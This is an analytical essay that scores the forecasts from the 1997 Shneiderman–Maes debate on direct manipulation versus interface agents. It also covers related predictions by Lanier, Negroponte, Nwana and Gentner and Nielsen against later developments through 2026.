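# How the 1990s predictions about interface agents turned out

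## The 1997 debate and how its predictions can be scored

In the 1990s, some researchers in human-computer interaction wanted people to keep operating software themselves, through visible controls. Others expected people to hand more and more of that work to programs, called agents, that would learn what they wanted and act for them. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland was the best-known advocate of visible controls, and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory was the best-known advocate of agents. They debated before two conference audiences in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Both made predictions that can now be checked against almost thirty years of computing.

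### The two ideas

Shneiderman coined the term direct manipulation in 1982 for a style he saw in systems that already worked well. *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, his paper for the first of the 1997 conferences, gave it three principles. The relevant objects and actions stay visible. The user acts on them physically, or presses labelled buttons, instead of typing commands in a complex syntax. Each operation is quick, incremental and reversible, and the user sees its effect at once (within a tenth of a second, he told the debate audience). An everyday example is dropping a file into a picture of a trash can, which Shneiderman still used years later in *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The file and the can are both on the screen, the file goes in, and the user can take it out again.

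Maes used the term "software agent" for a program that differs from ordinary software in four ways. It is personalised to one user's habits and preferences. It is proactive, so it can start something without a command. It is long-lived and keeps running while the user does other things. It is also adaptive, changing as the user's interests change. Maes took the word from travel agents, who use what they know about a customer to buy a ticket. Her own example was Firefly, a web service from the company she had co-founded, which kept track of people's tastes and told them about new films they had not asked about. Writers at the time also called these programs interface agents.

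Maes did not require all her examples to have the four properties. Kasbah, another program from her lab, sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask $12, go no lower than $9, finish within two months and drop the price only near the end, and Kasbah would then haggle with other people's agents. This is delegation, in which a person gives software a task and leaves the steps to it. In her account, though, the seller states every preference instead of the program learning them. The 1997 idea of an agent therefore already had two parts, learning what someone likes and carrying out what someone asks, and a product can have one without the other.

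The debate was about desktop computers, and neither speaker could point to a smartphone or a large language model. Shneiderman described the usual screen as having some 40 icons in two or three windows. The web was young and so slow that one of his demonstrations needed a couple of minutes to fetch a full-size medical image. Maes reminded the audience that twenty years earlier a file stayed where its owner had put it, whereas a web page might move or vanish overnight. Users had changed too, and the typical user she described spent a couple of hours a week online and could not program a video recorder.

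### The debates from 1995 to 2026

Maes and Shneiderman had already appeared together in 1995, on a panel at CHI, the field's main annual conference. The panel, *Dealing With Complexity*, was subtitled "Uniting Agents and Direct Manipulation" and also included David Canfield Smith of Apple.

By January 1997 the organisers had dropped the uniting. At the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI 97), Jim Alty moderated a formal debate in which each speaker had fifteen minutes to state a position and five for rebuttal. The floor then had about half an hour, and each side finished with a five-minute summing-up. Shneiderman showed videotapes of visual search tools. Maes brought no videos and described programs from her lab. They met again at CHI 97 in Atlanta in late March, and for that session Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*,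 set out the two positions in writing. (Miller worked at Apple's research laboratories.)

In an anecdote from the Atlanta debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was itself a sort of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was photographing the debate with that camera, and most of his pictures came out blurred because it had focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself, Wexelblat and perhaps the manufacturer.

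The debate was friendly, and the positions shifted. Shneiderman said that there were two Pattie Maeses and that he preferred the newer one, who emphasised user understanding and control. Maes replied that agents and direct manipulation were complementary. She said the two of them were looking at different problems, because his users were professionals with well-organised data and hers were untrained people on an unorganised web.

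The debate continued without Maes at the World Wide Web conference in May 1999, where a panel discussed which approach would best disentangle the web. The programme listed J. Alfredo Sánchez, Oren Etzioni and Henry Lieberman, Maes's colleague at MIT. *Agents vs. direct manipulation* (Sánchez, Etzioni and colleagues, 1999), the accompanying three-page paper, also listed Henry Kautz and Shneiderman as authors. Much later, Lieberman returned to the subject with Dinakar and Wu in *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, a workshop on blending agents and direct manipulation for use with large language models. Shneiderman stayed with the subject, and the title of his 2026 keynote for CHIIR, a conference on information retrieval, included "Supertools for Taking Control of Search".

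The organisers of UIST, a symposium on user interface software and technology, scheduled a keynote debate between Maes and Shneiderman in Detroit for 4 November 2026, with Cliff Lampe of the University of Michigan as moderator. They write in the announcement, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*, that neither side "won". In their view, direct manipulation remained the basis of graphical interfaces, touch screens, creative tools and dashboards, and Maes's vision also became real, "but often under different names", such as recommender systems and AI copilots.

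That summary is sensible, and it also suits the organisers, who are hosting a rematch. They do not specify what would have counted as winning, and if a vision can come true under any name, it is hard to see how it could have failed.

### Scoring a forecast

Much of what Shneiderman and Maes said in 1997 was preference or design advice, which events cannot prove right or wrong. Shneiderman stated a preference when he wrote that user control and responsibility "are highly desirable". Maes gave advice when she told designers to let users see the user model, meaning the program's stored picture of their tastes. Such statements are hard to separate from the forecasts because both appear in the same paragraphs. Shneiderman told the IUI audience that the future was moving towards information visualization, which is a forecast, and almost at once added that screens *should* show 4,000 items or more,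 which is advice that a phone with two dozen icons does not refute.

A claim about what people want is a forecast only if it includes a consequence. Shneiderman believed that most users want interfaces they can understand, predict and control, which by itself only describes users. But he also believed that users would quickly come to distrust a program that sometimes guesses wrong, and this can be checked.

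A forecast also needs a test that it could fail. In the written position for CHI 97, Maes argued that if untrained consumers were to use future computers effectively, "direct manipulation will have to give way to some form of delegation". The editors of *interactions* repeated the second half in their introduction and dropped the condition. With the condition, the claim is that untrained consumers would need delegation to use computers effectively. The spread of agents would not be enough to prove this, and a large population of untrained people who got on well with visible controls would count heavily against it. Because the claim concerns untrained people, evidence from trained operators in a power station's control room would do little to support or refute it.

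Timing should be scored separately from direction. Maes said in 1997 that the web browser was becoming "the one and only interface" and would be so a year later. Much everyday software did eventually move into the browser, but not by 1998, and "one and only" was always too strong. With a single score, we would have to choose between crediting the direction and penalizing the date. Most of the 1997 claims have no date, so they count as on time if they came true by about 2007. Ten years is generous, because both speakers were talking about products already on sale or running in their labs. The cut-off is a convention, but a stricter or looser one would only move some verdicts between "borne out" and "borne out late".

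The last problem is naming, which had already come up in 1997. Shneiderman reported that he had searched the Firefly website for agents and found none, only the news that the company had once been called Agents, Inc. He saw "a quite lovely, direct manipulation environment". Maes answered that the agent was there, watching the user's preferences and making recommendations, and that it did not need a cute character on the screen. Both could reasonably claim the product. Used loosely, the word "agent" could cover even a thermostat, so scoring should ignore the label and check what the software does against Maes's four properties for an agent and Shneiderman's three principles for direct manipulation. A product that has two of the four properties is partial evidence for Maes, and the score should record which two are missing.

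Six verdicts cover the cases.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The thing happened, in roughly the form described, by the stated date or by about 2007 |
| Borne out late | It happened in that form, but after that time |
| Borne out in another form | The function arrived, but in a different kind of product, under another name or with part of the idea missing |
| Failed | Events went the other way, or the allowed time passed and nothing close to it appeared |
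| Still open | The evidence is mixed, or the conditions for a test have only just arrived |
| Not a forecast | The speaker stated a preference or gave design advice |

### How the wording changes the score

Maes ended the IUI debate with a prediction whose score depends heavily on how it is read. She believed that people would have to delegate "to some extent", handing over some jobs, or pieces of them, to agents that would act on their behalf "or that can at least make suggestions".

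If suggestions are enough, an online shop that recommends books fulfills the prediction, and the verdict "borne out in another form" is almost automatic, since hardly any shopper thinks of those recommendations as an agent. If the agent must act, the recommendations don't count, because the customer still chooses and pays. The evidence must then come from software that carries out the task, such as the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026, in which a large language model chooses and uses tools in a loop to reach a goal the user has stated. On this reading the best possible verdict is "borne out late", and "still open" is safer if few people rely on such systems. If "have to" is taken strictly, the prediction means that people could not have managed without agents, and it fails if they managed perfectly well.

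The phrase "to some extent" makes the sentence almost impossible to prove wrong, but Maes's argument was bolder than her phrasing. She had told the audience that when the load gets too high there is "no other solution than to delegate", and she would not have needed fifteen minutes to argue only that a program might recommend a film. But she had also called the two approaches complementary, so it would be unfair to read "give way" as a forecast that visible controls would disappear. It is best to score suggestion and action as separate claims, and the stronger wording from CHI 97 as a third.

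### Hindsight and later technology

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was foreseeable all along. Here it mostly affects which predictions readers notice. At IUI 97, Maes described five programs from her lab. One was Firefly, a recommendation system, and another was Yenta, which read a user's e-mail and files to introduce them to strangers with the same rare interests. A reader in 2026 knows that recommendation systems became widespread, so the Firefly passage looks prophetic and Yenta is easy to overlook. Listing every claim before looking up what happened counters this bias.

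Hindsight also affects the participants' accounts. In his later essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman recalled that Maes had advanced "a vision of machine autonomy". The written position for CHI 97 supports this, since it describes agents that "can act autonomously" for their users. But Maes had also told the IUI audience that she preferred to avoid the term "autonomous agents", and that using an agent did not mean giving up all control. Shneiderman's summary omits these qualifications, which makes her position contrast more sharply with his own.

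The other bias is to judge an idea from the 1990s by technology that nobody then had. University seminars still teach the debate, and an exercise in Krishna's slides, *discussion 1*, reviewed it as a conference submission, with "2023 vs. 1997" among the important factors. The gap does matter, and it can distort a verdict in either direction. Maes's agents worked from keywords, other users' ratings, or rules that the user had written. A program that now books a trip from one typed sentence does something she hoped for, but by means she did not describe, and it would be too generous to credit her with foreseeing them. Shneiderman doubted in 1997 that "vague statements" of a goal would usually be effective as instructions to a computer. That was plainly right about the software of the day, and a language model released a quarter of a century later does not make it wrong. The model does count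 against his doubt if he meant it as a permanent limit. Claims about people are less affected by this bias. Maes's premise that human attention is limited, and Shneiderman's that people want to feel responsible for what they have done, did not depend on the hardware of 1997.

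## The case against agents and what its holders predicted

Shneiderman's case against agents began with people who loved their software, felt they had mastered it, and were eager to show it off to novices. In his IUI 97 paper, he attributed this to how closely the screen matched the task. A person who wants a short film thinks in minutes, and can use a slider marked in minutes without translating the request. In a command language, they first have to break the request into steps that the syntax allows.

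This has practical benefits. Novices can learn the basics by watching someone who knows the program, and people who use it only occasionally still remember how it works. Error messages are rarely necessary, because users see at once when an action is taking them the wrong way and can reverse it. Knowing they can reverse it also makes them less anxious.

Shneiderman then argued that users who start every action and can foresee its result will accept responsibility for that result. He told the IUI audience that responsibility would be the central issue of the debate, but this part of his case has the least evidence behind it. He had a laboratory and had long measured learning times and error rates, and in his summing-up he begged agent researchers to do the same ("Please, please, please do your studies"). The paper supports the claim that control makes people responsible by citing an essay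 by Jaron Lanier and Shneiderman's own earlier writing.

### FilmFinder and the yellow lines

Shneiderman argued mostly by demonstration. FilmFinder, which he and Christopher Ahlberg had presented in 1994, showed about 1,500 films as coloured dots on one screen. A dot's horizontal position showed the film's year, its height showed how popular the film was in video-shop rentals, and its colour showed the type of film. The user dragged a slider to set a maximum length, and the longer films disappeared. The user could then click a button to show only dramas or only action films, and zoom in on the corner with recent, popular films. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared automatically, and clicking one opened a card with a description and the actors. Another control found films by actor (Sean Connery in the demonstration). Because the display redrew within 100 milliseconds,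 users could watch the dots thin out as they dragged a slider, and drag it back if the limit was too strict.

Shneiderman reported that people found information faster with FilmFinder and HomeFinder, a related program for houses, than with natural language queries. The result favours his side, but the comparison was only with the query software of the early 1990s. Films and houses also have well-defined fields, such as length or number of bedrooms, and sliders don't help someone find a film with the same mood as another.

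His best example came from a general-purpose version of the same software, which his lab used on the records of a juvenile justice department. In Shneiderman and Maes, he described a display of 4,700 young offenders, with age from 10 to 19 along the bottom and the number of days until a decision on their treatment plan up the side. The department's rules set a limit of 25 days, but far more dots than it had expected were well above that. The display also had some yellow lines that nobody could explain. Shneiderman's team suspected a bug until they clicked on the dots and found that all of these youths came from one county and had arrived on the same day, charged with possession of narcotics. The lines represented drug busts, after which the department had put everyone on treatment plans at the same time.

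Shneiderman concluded that it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. The example is good, but the conclusion is too strong. A program that looked for unusual clusters of cases with the same date, county and charge would have flagged these without having to anticipate drug busts. The people had the advantage afterwards, when they had to decide whether the pattern was a bug, a scandal or a busy day for the police.

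LifeLines, another of his displays, is a better example of the value of overviews. It put a youth's whole case history on one screen, with placements and court cases as horizontal lines, and included a note about suicide risk on that first screen. A caseworker who had no reason to search for such a note would still see it.

### Automation that the user specifies

Shneiderman objected to software that guesses, not to automation itself. Designers at the time were proposing menus that would change as a user got faster, and he thought even an occasional surprise of this kind would put people off. The user would have to stop, work out what had happened and perhaps find a way back, and would then worry about the next change. He thought asking permission first would only partly help, because the questions would also interrupt the work.

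Shneiderman treated the guessing approach fairly in the paper. He described Allen Cypher's program EAGER, which watched people work in HyperCard, an Apple program for building linked screens of information. When EAGER detected two similar sequences of actions, it displayed a small smiling cat and offered to do the remaining repetitions. Cypher tested it on seven people, and it succeeded on two specific tasks. Shneiderman called this encouraging but added that the approach had proven hard to generalise.

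Instead of agents, he wanted users to show the computer what to repeat. Car radios already worked this way. The driver tunes to a station and holds down a button, which can then be pressed to bring the station back later. Word processors could also record a series of commands and replay them. But he admitted to the IUI audience that graphical interfaces still lacked such recorders after 15 years, and he called this embarrassing. It was also awkward for his argument, because graphical interfaces were the most common kind, and his preferred alternative was no more available in them than agents were.

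Shneiderman's case was stronger for systems where mistakes have serious consequences. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, he answered that operators who cannot tell what an automatic system will do are likely to switch it off in an emergency, even if it would have helped. He said that people under that pressure can only do what they have rehearsed.

### Shneiderman's forecasts

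His predictions are scattered through the paper and the debate, and some are reports of past failures that only imply a forecast. The table lists each prediction with an outcome that would count against it.

| Subject | What Shneiderman expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall direction | Direct manipulation is more likely than "adaptive, autonomous, intelligent agents" to influence advanced interfaces | Designers build most advanced interfaces around agents |
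| Screens | Interfaces move towards information visualization (the figure of 4,000 items or more was advice) | Visualization stays a specialist tool |
| Natural language | It "has not been a success", and direct manipulation is "the surviving technology" | Ordinary users type requests for work they used to do with visible controls |
| Human-like characters | The anthropomorphic or social interface is "not to be the future of computing" | A product with a human-like persona keeps a mass market |
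| Speech | It will not be "a generally usable tool", only a help to disabled users and to people whose hands or eyes are busy or who must move about | People with free hands and eyes routinely choose to speak |
| Wrong guesses | Users quickly distrust software whose inferences are occasionally wrong | People go on relying on software that they know makes mistakes |
| Hidden adaptation | Algorithms that adapt below the interface may bring benefits if the visible behaviour stays predictable | Adaptation brings no benefit, or users accept it even where it makes the interface unpredictable |
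| Collaborative filtering (recommending items from the ratings of people with similar tastes) | It becomes important in many domains | It stays confined to films and music |
| Responsibility | Talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermines human responsibility | People who use software under that label take as much responsibility as anyone else |

According to the press release from CHI 97 (1997), the side opposed to agents also expected improvements in existing techniques to serve "well into the future". That prediction is too vague to score.

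Some of his reasons were weaker than others. He argued against natural language by pointing to products that had vanished from the market, such as Symantec's Q&A and Lotus HAL, which let people query a database or run a spreadsheet in ordinary English. He cited chatty bank machines and Microsoft Bob, a failed program in which cartoon figures guided the user, as evidence against characters. These failures are weak evidence against either idea, because later products may be better.

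He had stronger reasons for doubting speech. Speaking a command, he said, uses short-term and working memory, which people also need for the problem they are working on, while pointing with the hand can go on in parallel with thinking. If that is right, it stays right however good the recognition software gets. But he also called it a hurdle for designers and not a barrier, so it can't support a flat prediction that speech would fail. (What became of speech, characters and visualization belongs with the later history of visible interfaces.)

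He conceded "half a point" to Maes on hidden adaptation. He accepted clever algorithms out of the user's sight, as long as the controls behaved as before. A disk constantly rearranges where it stores things, yet a file still comes back when its owner asks for it. A car engine adjusts itself to the temperature and the fuel mixture, and the driver just steps on the gas.

Shneiderman's comparisons cover less than he wanted them to. The disk and the engine adapt to keep the result the same. Collaborative filtering, his other example, adapts in a way that changes the result, so two people who press the same button get different films, and one person may get different films next month. Users can predict what the button does but not which films it will list. In 1997 Shneiderman left open which of the two has to be predictable, and much of the later argument over who won depends on the answer.

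### Lanier's objection

Lanier, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual reality, objected to agents for different reasons. In *Agents of Alienation*, which the magazine *interactions* published in 1995, he called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He argued that it was wrong because it spoiled the feedback that leads to good design. Users can tell a good tool from a bad one, but they make allowances for a program they believe to be clever.

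Lanier argued that agents were evil because of what they do to people. An agent and an ordinary filter may be the same program, he said, and differ only in the user's attitude. People defer to an agent because it is supposed to be smart, and start to think of it as something like a person. In his view, they then come to see themselves as something like the computer, and limit themselves to the categories it contains. An agent makes this worse because it also holds a model of its users, who keep to the behaviour the model can represent without noticing. He wrote that owners of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, contorted themselves to take down simple notes and favoured tasks that happened to fit into a database.

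He also listed what he called the practical problems, which are now the most interesting part of the essay. If people see the world through agents, he argued, advertisers will try to influence the agents, "through bribing, hacking, whatever". Agents will resemble one another more than people do, so they will become a bottleneck in a network that was supposed to be open. And because an agent has only a cartoon of its owner's interests, it will show the owner a cartoon of the world. Someone who likes Balinese ritual, for example, will end up with a travel game show. The choices the owner makes from what the agent shows will then confirm the agent's cartoon of the owner.

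Lanier gave the advertising forecast in more detail in a second essay, *My Problem with Agents*, written for *Wired*. He predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies", which would learn the inner workings of agents and design material to attract them, as flowers attract bees. Ordinary people without that knowledge would attract no agents and become invisible. This worried him less in music than in medicine or a child's schooling. He noted that many people were already adapting themselves to a crude model by arranging their lives around the databases that calculate credit ratings.

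Lanier's main claim is hard to test, partly because of how he defined his terms. He granted that a profile users could see and edit would satisfy him, but said there would then be no agent left. By that definition, a program that followed Maes's own advice and let users see their profiles might not be an agent. The thesis that all agents are harmful then becomes partly true by definition. He also argued, against the Turing test, that if people can no longer tell a machine from a person, the machine may have become smarter or the people stupider. His own forecast has the same difficulty, because it's hard to show that people have simplified themselves without a record of what they were like before.

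Still, researchers could test his claim that only the attitude differs. They could give two groups an identical filter, lead only one group to believe it is an intelligent agent, and compare how far each group's requests narrow over time. The advertising forecast needs no experiment, because it is about money and can be checked against what companies do. The later discussion of whose interests an agent serves covers this forecast.

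Lanier and Shneiderman both wanted software that users could inspect and adjust, but they had different worries. Shneiderman feared that people would not understand their software or take responsibility for what it did, and the clear buttons on the website of Maes's Firefly had delighted him. Those buttons would not have reassured Lanier if the site kept a hidden profile and someone could pay to influence its recommendations. He worried about capture, meaning that someone else would end up steering the agent, and through it the person, while the person was perfectly content.

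### The restatements of 2021 and 2026

By 2021 Shneiderman was arguing for control on grounds of safety. In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he called it dangerous to start from machine autonomy, and cited stock-market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These cases are serious, but they do little to settle his argument with Maes, who had said in 1997 that she was working on applications where errors have only minor consequences. He also complained about "surveillance capitalism", in which companies turn private data into targeted advertising. That complaint is closer to the kind of application Maes worked on, and closer to Lanier's objection than to anything Shneiderman had said in the debate.

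The essay also made a new forecast that future technologies are more likely to be "supertools and active appliances" than teammates or partners. He used "supertool" to mean highly automated software that extends what a person can do and leaves the person in charge. His examples included remotely operated drones, surgical devices and digital cameras. He wrote that digital cameras contain a lot of AI but still let users take the picture they want, although his own autofocus camera had failed to do this in Atlanta. He conceded that voice interfaces were the only human-like social robots to have succeeded as a consumer product.

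Chatbots further challenged the 1997 position. In his CHIIR keynote on 23 March 2026, Shneiderman called generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed" and asked for the same comprehensible, predictable and controllable interfaces as before, according to Shah and White's *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction* (2026). In his *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), sent to his mailing list a week later, he proposed that users begin with a request in natural language, with a control panel alongside as a reminder of other possibilities. They would then refine the request by rewording it or choosing from further panels of buttons, sliders and check boxes. AI could set the defaults and make recommendations.

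His example was ChatGPT, which he said had 25 built-in styles that most users did not know about. A panel lets people recognise what they might ask for, instead of having to recall it as they do with a blank box. He showed a design that displayed goals, styles, tones and formats. He predicted that with such an interface, more users would take on ambitious tasks and experts would become "SuperExperts".

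This is a bigger change than he made it sound, because natural language was a failed technology in 1997 and is where the user starts in 2026. What remains of the old argument is the claim that words alone are not enough. That claim is plausible, and an experiment could test it. Shneiderman offered no measurements for his panel, though he had once told agent researchers to stop arguing and run studies. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington, one of the conference chairs, suggested a design competition to find an interface "measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window".

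Shah also disputed the word "tool". Shneiderman had written to him before the conference that AI is "just a tool (or a supertool)" and that only people have intentions. Shah accepted this as a description of what the systems are, but argued that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know and weaken their motivation to learn, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. Lanier had made much the same point about attitudes in 1995, and giving users a better control panel does not address it.

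Ryen White of Microsoft, the other chair, wrote to Shneiderman after the talk that he found questions of control especially interesting now that AI can take on long and complex tasks. The panel Shneiderman proposed helps a person state a request, but not follow what an agent does in the hour after that. Shneiderman himself had complained in 1997 that agent designs rarely let users monitor the agent's performance.

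## The case for agents and what its holders predicted

Maes complained in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (Communications of the ACM, July 1994) that direct manipulation requires people to start every task explicitly and monitor every event. Elon University, which collects early predictions about computer networks, quotes her conclusion that this "will have to change" before untrained people can get the full benefit of networked computers.

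Maes's alternative was "indirect management", a term from Alan Kay, a pioneer of graphical interfaces. In the passages quoted in Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes, the user and the program cooperate, and either can start an exchange. The program would work alongside the user like a personal assistant. In a paper with Robyn Kozierok (1993), Maes had credited the idea to Kay and to Nicholas Negroponte, the founding director of the MIT Media Laboratory.

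### Why people would have to delegate

In her 1997 debate with Shneiderman, Maes gave a simple version of the argument. The network changed constantly, most new users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of, but nobody's attention span was growing. Many people in the audience, she said, already gave students or personal assistants work they could have done themselves, because they were too busy. She expected computer users to reach the same point and to need "extra eyes or extra ears" to look out for interesting things, and extra hands to act for them.

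The comparison with busy managers is good, but it doesn't prove that people had to delegate. Overloaded people also ignore things, and better tools let them get through more themselves. Delegating also creates work, because someone has to explain the job and check the result. Maes had a stronger argument about the limits of visualization. Unlike FilmFinder's tidy list of films, the web had so many contributors and so little common structure that she saw no way to visualize it at all.

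Her best argument, which does not depend on overload, is that people sometimes don't want to do a task themselves. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she wouldn't fix it, because she did not want to bother with cars. Better controls, like those in Shneiderman's videotapes, don't help in that case. She also said that people sometimes want to be couch potatoes and wait for a film suggestion instead of finding one with "4,000 sliders".

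Maes also used the example of a mechanic to answer her critics. Lanier had warned that agents would make people stupid. Maes admitted that she would never learn about cars, but she preferred to learn about other things as long as she could call a mechanic or a motoring association. Some critics said that using an agent meant giving up all control. She replied that she tells a mechanic which part to fix, but not how to fix it. She was happy to give up control of the details if the result was more or less satisfactory and saved her time.

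The mechanic analogy makes delegation look safer than it often is. A car owner can notice that the engine doesn't start and complain to the mechanic, but someone who uses a program to filter the news cannot easily tell which articles it left out.

### How the agents would learn

The programs Maes described included Letizia and the Remembrance Agent. Letizia, by Henry Lieberman, collected keywords from the pages a user visited and followed links from the current page to look for matches. It might tell a scuba diver on an entertainment site that one link led to pages about diving in Florida. *Software agents* (Nwana, 1996), a survey by a researcher at the telecommunications company BT, explained that browsers encourage people to follow one chain of links deep into the web, so it was useful for Letizia to search broadly in the meantime. The Remembrance Agent ran inside a text editor. While its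 user wrote an e-mail, it retrieved the five most relevant old messages with the same keywords.

According to Nwana's summary of the 1994 paper, an agent could learn by watching and imitating its owner, from feedback, from explicit instructions, or by asking other people's agents. Its owner would trust it more as it became more competent. Maes also required the work to be repetitive, so that the agent would have something to learn from, and to differ from person to person, because otherwise a programmer could build in the knowledge once for everybody. Sorting mail and scheduling meetings meet both conditions. Much of the work people give to human assistants, such as planning a one-time trip, does not meet both.

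There was little evidence that learning of this kind saved anyone work. A calendar agent at Carnegie Mellon University had learned several thousand rules about its users' preferences over a combined five years of use. Mitchell and his colleagues, who reported the results, wrote that nobody had yet shown that such knowledge significantly reduced workload. Nwana pointed out that reducing workload was the main reason for interface agents. He also cited Bob Balaban, a systems architect at Lotus Notes, who said he knew exactly what he wanted and did not need a program to learn it from his behaviour. Nwana concluded that people's desire for interface agents might be "just another working hypothesis".

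### Maes's forecasts

Maes had made bolder predictions in *Intelligent Software*, her 1995 article for *Scientific American*, than she did in the debate. She predicted that the average person would have many "digital proxies" operating in different places at once. Some would guide people through complex online spaces, others would search for information, and some might have the authority to shop. She expected almost anyone to have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had then. Her sentence about direct manipulation having to give way to delegation, which she reused for CHI 97, comes from this article.

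She also wrote that people would speak or gesture to their agents, which would appear as "living" entities with facial expressions and body language. At IUI 97 Shneiderman attributed this forecast to the old Pattie Maes. She replied that the quotation came from her group's website and described other research, such as animated characters for virtual environments. But the forecast also appears in the 1995 article, which is about software agents for ordinary users, so Shneiderman had a point and the forecast still counts. By 1997 she had changed her mind, which was reasonable. She said that the most successful agents were "pretty much invisible", and she wanted speech only for people whose hands were busy, or as an extra channel.

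Her opinion of simple agents had improved too. In 1995 she thought that commercial agents barely deserved to be called agents, because they usually just followed rules that a user had specified. Two years later she said that most of the successful ones relied on either user programming or machine learning. Both times she contrasted her work with traditional artificial intelligence, in which engineers supply a program with knowledge about the world. An e-mail program built that way would need to know, for example, that bosses have assistants and that assistants should know about meetings.

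The table lists her forecasts with their dates. The entries on invisible agents and machine learning were originally descriptions of agents in 1997, so they are forecasts only if she expected the pattern to continue.

| Date | What Maes expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 1997 | Direct manipulation has to give way to some form of delegation if untrained people are to use computers effectively | Untrained people manage well with visible controls |
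| 1995 | The average person has many digital proxies, some with authority to buy things | People use few of them and make their own purchases |
| 1995 | People speak or gesture to agents that look alive on the screen | Agents stay out of sight, and people go on typing and pointing |
| 1995 | Her learning mail agent becomes a product, probably within two years | No such product by the end of 1997 |
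| 1997 | The desktop metaphor does not fit the networked world | People handle networked information comfortably with windows, icons and folders |
| 1997 | Designers cannot cope with growing complexity by adding more sliders and buttons | Better visible controls keep up with the growth |
| 1997 | Agents complement direct manipulation, and operate an application as its user does | Agents replace visible interfaces, or work only through channels that users never see |
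| 1997 | Most agents have no human-like character and no natural-language interface | The most widely used agents have a persona or take requests in ordinary language |
| 1997 | Successful agents rely on machine learning or user programming | Agents built on hand-coded knowledge succeed instead |
| 1997 | Agents are very useful where errors cost little, and very hard to make reliable enough to be always right | People reject them even for minor tasks, or agents soon become dependable enough for critical ones |
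| 1997 | Agents succeed only if users understand and trust them and never feel out of control | People go on using agents that they neither understand nor feel able to control |

The mail forecast, from a *Wired* interview that Elon University also quotes, is unusually easy to check because it has a date.

The condition about control is harder to apply. Maes wanted an agent whose owner "feels in control or has control" when they want it. Feeling in control is different from having it, since a reassuring screen can make people feel in charge of a program they cannot stop. Her other statements suggest she wanted both. She said users had to be able to bypass the agent and control things as much as they wished.

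She also overstated what agents could do when she claimed they would work like users. She described an agent as someone looking over the user's shoulder, noticing habits and offering to take over some tasks. But the calendar agent from her own lab, according to Nwana, could only work with applications that other software could record and control. A person can use any program with a screen and a keyboard.

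### Negroponte, the analysts and the Anti-Mac

Negroponte went further than Maes in the mid-1990s. He wanted a digital butler that would answer the phone, recognise the callers and interrupt its owner only when appropriate, and he predicted that there would be many of them, both in the network and at their owners' side. He thought it was already obvious that people wanted to delegate more and directly manipulate computers less. He valued an agent's familiarity with its owner more than its raw intelligence, and argued that Albert Einstein would be no help as a temporary replacement for a sick secretary.

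That is a good argument for agents that learn about their owners, but Negroponte's evidence came from people. He praised his pager for delivering only timely and relevant messages in perfect English, which it could do because every message went through one person who knew where he was and what he considered important.

Market analysts made similarly hopeful forecasts. Nwana reported that Ovum, a British market research company, expected agent software and products in the United States and Europe to be worth at least $3.9 billion by 2000, up from an estimated $476 million in 1995, which implies growth of about 52% a year. He also quoted a 1995 forecast by Guilfoyle that in ten years agents would affect most new IT development and many consumer products would contain them. Nwana called such market predictions "perhaps overly optimistic", but he warned that information-based organisations that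 did not invest might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Looking back at the field in *A perspective on software agents research*, Nwana and Ndumu (1999) thought Ovum had "wildly speculated".

The Ovum figure is hard to check without knowing what it included. Nwana complained that another writer had counted fax redial as a simple agent. His own forecasts were more modest. He expected basic mail-filtering and calendar agents in the short term and better applications of most kinds within three to five years. He also predicted "comfortably" that many vendors would call their products agents when they were not. Guilfoyle similarly warned that customers who had read about smart agents doing half their work might be disappointed to receive "if-then" rules for routing messages.

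Nwana and Ndumu explained why the more ambitious agents had not arrived. They imagined a program that would arrange a trip from a town outside London to the East Coast of the United States. It would have to find airline, hotel and car rental systems, and then agree with them on what words meant. "First leg", for example, has a clear meaning in travel but may mean something else elsewhere. They thought researchers were seriously underestimating this problem. Web pages were little help, because designers had made them for human readers and mixed the useful information with formatting instructions. An agent that could use a website as a person does would avoid much of the difficulty, but nobody knew how to build one.

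In *The Anti-Mac Interface* (1996), Don Gentner and Jakob Nielsen of Sun Microsystems asked what would happen if designers violated the principles behind the Apple Macintosh, much as mathematicians had arrived at non-Euclidean geometry by dropping a basic assumption. They had tried out the idea the year before at CHI, where Austin Henderson and Don Norman of Apple defended the Macintosh. Gentner and Nielsen's abstract for that session, *The Anti-Mac* (1995), listed direct manipulation and user control among the principles to violate. Their alternative relied on language, richer descriptions of the objects in the computer, expert users, and control shared between the user and the computer.

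*Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes much of the reasoning. Pointing works for things on the screen, but a user can also ask to be notified if a message arrives from Emily, before any such message exists. Gentner and Nielsen complained that direct manipulation turns someone who should be an executive giving high-level instructions into an assembly-line worker repeating the same task. They expected it to be some time before a computer could hold a normal conversation. They proposed a "pidgin language", a simplified language for giving it instructions, and wanted the computer to negotiate unclear requests as a reference librarian does. It would report less as it gained the user's trust, as a supervisor stops checking on an experienced employee.

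This was a different future from the one Maes described. She wanted agents because users were untrained, while Gentner and Nielsen thought it reasonable for people to spend several years learning to communicate with computers. Maes also said that most agents did not use natural language, which was the centre of the Anti-Mac design. An outcome can therefore support delegation and still count against one of these versions of it. (Nielsen, grading the paper himself in 2026, called language his biggest hit and expert users his biggest miss.)

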